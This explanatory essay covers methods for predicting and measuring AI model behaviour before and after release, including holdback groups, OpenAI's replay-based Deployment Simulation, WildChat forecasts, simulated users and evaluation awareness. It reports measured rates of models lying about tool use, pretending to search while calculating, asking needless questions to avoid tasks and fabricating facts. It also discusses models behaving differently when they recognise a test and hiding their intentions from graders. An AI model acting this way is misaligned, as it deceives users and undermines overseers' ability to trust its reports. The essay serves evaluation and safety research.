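### Fewer kinds of reply

One way to make weighting workable is to sort replies into a few categories. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) calculates weights over groups of similar sentences. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) train a model to sort replies into a few categories that help predict the outcome and that the old system used in most situations. They then estimate which category works best in each situation.

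To put the result into practice, Schweisthal and colleagues draw replies from the old model until one falls into the chosen category. If the model asks about the sister's view in 5% of its replies, this takes 20 attempts on average. Drawing from the old model ensures that replies in a category are the same kind that the researchers evaluated. A newly trained model might ask about the sister in a colder way, and the estimate from the old logs would no longer apply to it. The method is therefore good for getting better replies out of an existing model, but not for finding out what a new one would do.

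Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, kept weights manageable by considering only which tool the coach used, if any, and whether its answer was short or detailed, which leaves eight combinations. Always using a tool had the highest estimated overall score, but appeared to harm people with low health literacy and high self-confidence.

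The data came from seven people, so the four subgroups averaged fewer than two people each. Always using a tool scored lower than never using one on both parts of the evaluation that the paper reports separately, tool results and satisfaction. It scored higher only when the researchers combined the parts using different weights for people with high and low health literacy. The study shows how to do the calculation, but it is very weak evidence about how a health coach should behave.

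Researchers can also raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A power of 0.5, for example, turns a weight of 17,000 into about 130. This makes the estimate more stable but introduces bias. Doubly robust methods, which *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reviews, combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. They are accurate in large samples if either the weights or the model is correct. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, doubly robust methods did no better than fresh replies alone.

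Weighting single replies also misses their cumulative effect. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of one message from the effects of being assigned a chatbot and of cumulative exposure to it. By the fifth turn, a more candid model would have led the user to write different messages, and the old log doesn't contain that conversation.

### Holding back a group

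With all these methods, researchers try to reconstruct a comparison that the company could have created when it released the model. The easiest way to create it is to keep some randomly chosen users on the old model for a few weeks. Both groups then experience the same seasons and news, and a single grader can score both sets of conversations.

The group that is held back can be small. To detect a fall from 25% to 12.5% in relationship conversations with 80% power, a company would need about 150 such conversations per group, each from a different person, ignoring grader error. About 0.7% of the conversations in Anthropic's sample were requests for relationship guidance, so the company would need roughly 21,000 users per group, with one randomly chosen conversation from each. Detecting a smaller improvement would take more users, but a company with millions could still hold back only a small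 fraction of them, who would keep the model that everyone had the week before.

A holdback shows the effect of the whole release. To tell whether the protocol caused the improvement, the company also needs a matched model that went through the same training without it. Anthropic could make such a model by leaving out the relationship scenarios and repeating the training steps that followed, then run it through its stress test without any users. If repeating those steps on its largest model is too expensive, testing a smaller one would at least show whether the scenarios can have this effect.

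The most informative version combines the two by giving the held-back users the matched model instead of the old one. Any difference between the groups would then be due to the protocol or to chance. The company could also ask both groups a month later whether they had made up with the person they quarrelled with.

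## Can old conversations predict how a new model will behave?

A holdback gives results only after people have used the new model for a while. Before release, a developer can instead use replay, in which the new model is given the opening part of a past conversation and writes the next response, which the developer then studies. Anthropic's stress test used conversations that had already gone wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a version that uses a representative sample of ordinary conversations, so the share of bad responses can be used to forecast how often they will occur in live use.

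### Deployment Simulation, step by step

OpenAI calls this version Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
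3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to live conversations and compare the rates.

For example, a woman might describe a quarrel, receive a sympathetic reply from the old model, and then ask, "So I was right to block her?" The new model answers that last message, and a grader labels only the new answer.

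The last step means the forecast can be refuted, which is usually not true of a benchmark score. If a developer predicts 10 cases per 100,000 responses and the live rate is 40, the prediction was wrong. But the same grader produces both numbers, so a good match shows only that replay predicts what the grader will report. If the grader misses subtle flattery, neither number will include it.

### The test on four releases

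Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about the results of a web search.

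The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the live results the next day. They therefore made all the forecasts before seeing the results, but only the first set before the release. For the earlier models, they worked out afterwards what replay would have predicted.

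They compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. This comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. In each case, the question was whether the behaviour would become more or less common:

| Actual change in the live rate | Replay right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
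| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Replay did much better on large changes, but three of the five cases where the methods' results differed concern extremism. None of the models had produced extremist content in response to the difficult prompts, so those prompts couldn't be used to predict whether such content would become more or less common. A harder set of extremism prompts might have narrowed the gap between the methods.

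A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it has to rely on the forecasts. In the published figures, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12. In one of the two misses, replay predicted that help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half with GPT-5.2, but it rose by about a quarter.

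The forecast rates had a median error of 1.5-fold, according to OpenAI, so if the live rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or 6.7. Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will correlate strongly. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that simply repeat GPT-5.2's live rates.

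### Where the forecasts failed

The assumption that nothing will change turned out to be hard to beat. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the live results would be if it were right. For a forecast rate $p$ and $K$ cases in $N$ responses, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big],$$

and lower is better. Replay scored better than the no-change assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better ($p = 0.66$). Some of the largest successes and failures, together with two behaviours that matter for personal advice, were as follows (rates per 100,000 responses):

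| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions to avoid doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
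| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became more common, and these two results roughly cancel out. Replay underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

The registered forecasts had listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues found the mistake after seeing the results, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. They also corrected an error in the comparison with difficult prompts. Replay still did better in that comparison, on 6 of 9 behaviours ($p = 0.047$), but they don't treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the results.

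Replay predicted the new rate more accurately than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 others. A developer might therefore investigate when replay forecasts a large change, and otherwise expect the old rate to continue.

Sycophancy in personal advice wasn't one of the 20 categories, but the last two rows of the table are the closest to it. In both, the forecast was slightly below the old model's rate, but the live rate rose above it. For emotional reliance, the live rate was three times the forecast. One possible reason is that reliance builds over several turns, and an opening written with GPT-5.2 doesn't contain whatever GPT-5.4 would have said earlier to encourage it.

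### Imperfect simulation and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these by replaying its own conversations. Let $r(5.4)$ be the live rate, and let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. Then

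$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} \;=\; \frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right compares simulated and live responses to conversations from the same period, so it measures the error from simulation. The second compares simulated responses to conversations from different sources, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. Suppose the forecast was 10, the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gave 12, and the live rate was 30. Then the simulation made the forecast too low by a factor of 2.5, and the change in conversations lowered it by a further factor of 1.2.

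The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation must account for at least a factor of eight in the error on calculator hacking. They suspect the problem was in the software that generated the replayed responses, which differed from the live system. They have since fixed it. This is encouraging, because a company can repair its software more easily than it can foresee what users will ask. It can also look for such faults before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rate of a behavior with the live rate.

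The conversations may have mattered little because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only about three months apart and people used them for similar things. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded. Rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of that. The researchers now think using only the most recent conversations would have worked better.

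Simulation is hardest when a model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate study of about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI staff, a second model simulated the tools' responses. Another model then tried to pick the real session from a pair containing one real and one simulated session. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only connections to network services.

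### Using replay to test a protocol

The forecasts describe a whole release, but replay can also isolate a protocol if two matched models, one trained with it and one without, continue the same openings. Using the same openings makes the comparison more precise as well as fair. Suppose a grader finds sycophancy from both models in 200 of 2,000 openings, from the untrained model alone in 100, and from the trained model alone in 40. The rates are 15% and 12%. The openings on which the models agree cancel out, which leaves a margin of error of

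$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 + 0.02 - (0.05-0.02)^2}{2000}} \approx 1.2 \text{ percentage points.}$$

If each model had answered its own random sample of 2,000 openings, the margin would have been 2.1 points, too wide to interpret a three-point difference with much confidence. Narrowing the margin to 1.2 points would have taken over three times as many openings.

This is strong evidence about one reply, but replay can't show how the woman would have answered it or whether it would have left her better off, since she never saw it. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. Those forecasts were of how often 20 behaviours occur, so later turns could still matter for someone who changes their mind slowly.

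### WildChat for outside researchers

Only the company that runs a product has its recent conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether outsiders could use WildChat instead, even though its conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write a new final response to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the resulting misalignment rates with OpenAI's private data.

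Williams and colleagues report that, across GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%. An outsider could use WildChat to learn which failures are common and which are rare, but would often pick the wrong model as the safer one.

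Individual forecasts could be much further off. In the analysis by Sheahan and Carroll, which added two older models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours involving tools and longer tasks than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories, most of which are these six, unless a few extreme misses dominate the comparison. Larger errors for these behaviours still make sense, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

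Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which graders use to tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error on misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

WildChat allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in artificial high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. This may be because ordinary chats reveal something about how a model behaves when much is at stake. It may also be because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as inventing facts, in which case the agreement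 would be little evidence about serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't determine which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking with a second judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Simulated users

Researchers can continue a replayed conversation past the first new reply by having a language model play the user. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM with simulated users before testing it with people. Simulated users are cheap to run and can continue for as long as needed, but their replies are useful only if they resemble what a person would have written.

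Most comparisons of simulated users with real people have used τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests such as returning an order. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench's 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did.

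A smaller study looked at which tasks and people the simulators get wrong. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shopping tasks on which a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with a simulated user in anywhere from none to all of five attempts. The average across these tasks was 50%. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks close, but the average conceals errors in both directions:

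| Tasks | Success with a simulated user | Success with people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% |

Regression to the mean probably explains part of the first gap, because the researchers chose tasks on which all five attempts had failed, and a sixth might have succeeded. It can't easily explain the second gap, because simulated success averaged about 68% across all the shopping tasks. If anything, regression should have raised the success rate on tasks chosen for a rate of 60%.

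With the same agent, success on the full set of shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. Simulated and real success typically differed by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Agents also succeeded less often for the second group, on 39.4% of tasks compared with 50.6% for the first. A developer that tested only with simulated users could miss that its assistant serves one group worse.

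*SimulatorArena* (2025) reported a more favourable result from 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. When simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. This is compatible with the other findings, because a simulator that rates every assistant one point too high can still put them in the right order. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for choosing which of ten draft protocols to test on people, even if they can't predict how satisfied people will be.

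Profiles don't always make a model's predictions about people more accurate. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) tested how well GPT models could predict where 3,431 people would click on pictures of websites and apps. The models' click patterns differed significantly from people's in 53% of tasks, and neither detailed personas nor a newer model made a worthwhile difference. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, a company whose platform runs such studies with people, and clicking on a picture is very different from discussing a quarrel. But the study gives reason not to assume that a convincing persona will behave like the person it describes.

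Being too cooperative is about the worst fault a simulated user could have in a test of a sycophancy protocol, because a simulator that politely accepts criticism will lead the developer to underestimate how many people would argue with a candid assistant or leave it. The developer could check for this by having the simulator continue conversations from the control arm of an earlier trial and comparing how often it and the real participants pushed back.

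### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Replay also has an advantage over artificial scenarios because it uses openings from real conversations. A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently, so its results may not carry over to live use.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from live use or a test. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering for explicit statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and, separately, for any thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

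| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

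The copy recognized nearly all conventional tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Many of the live conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. By all three measures, replay was far closer to live use than the alignment tests were.

But in this comparison GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier replies aren't in its own style. Measuring awareness again when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations would show whether the difference in style affects it.

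A model may also recognize a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice Mythos made, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. These numbers aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because the scenarios were artificial and the method was different, but they suggest that written reasoning can understate a model's awareness of being tested.

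As cheema points out, Anthropic published little about whether awareness of being tested made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much. A model might behave well to pass a test, or take risks because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. A developer could estimate the effect on sycophancy by taking the openings of real conversations about quarrels and rewriting a random half to look like exam questions with the same facts. If the model flatters less in the rewritten half, its scores on artificial scenarios are probably too good.

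### Rare, severe and concealed misbehaviour

OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Researchers can look for such failures by replaying riskier conversations and weighting the results, but if a new ability creates a new danger, old conversations may not include the situation that triggers it.

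An audit for unknown problems can also miss them. Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4's live conversations, so they rule out any that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. They assume that their audit would catch every kind that appeared at least ten times in roughly 700,000 conversations. Their evidence for this is a single retrospective test, in which the audit of replayed conversations found calculator hacking, a fairly common problem that first appeared with GPT-5.1.

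Concealed misbehaviour is even harder to predict. Several of OpenAI's graders check the model's written reasoning for signs of intent, and they will fail if a model leaves its intentions out. A model could also behave well in every ordinary chat and misbehave only in rare situations where it has something to gain. Replaying more ordinary chats wouldn't reveal this, even if the model never suspected it was being tested.

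Developers have to rely on indirect arguments about such cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several, including experience with earlier models, the current models' training and the monitoring of their use inside the company. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

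The review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their reason for thinking the risk is low will also weaken as models become more capable, even if replay, simulated users and conventional tests keep producing the same reassuring results.
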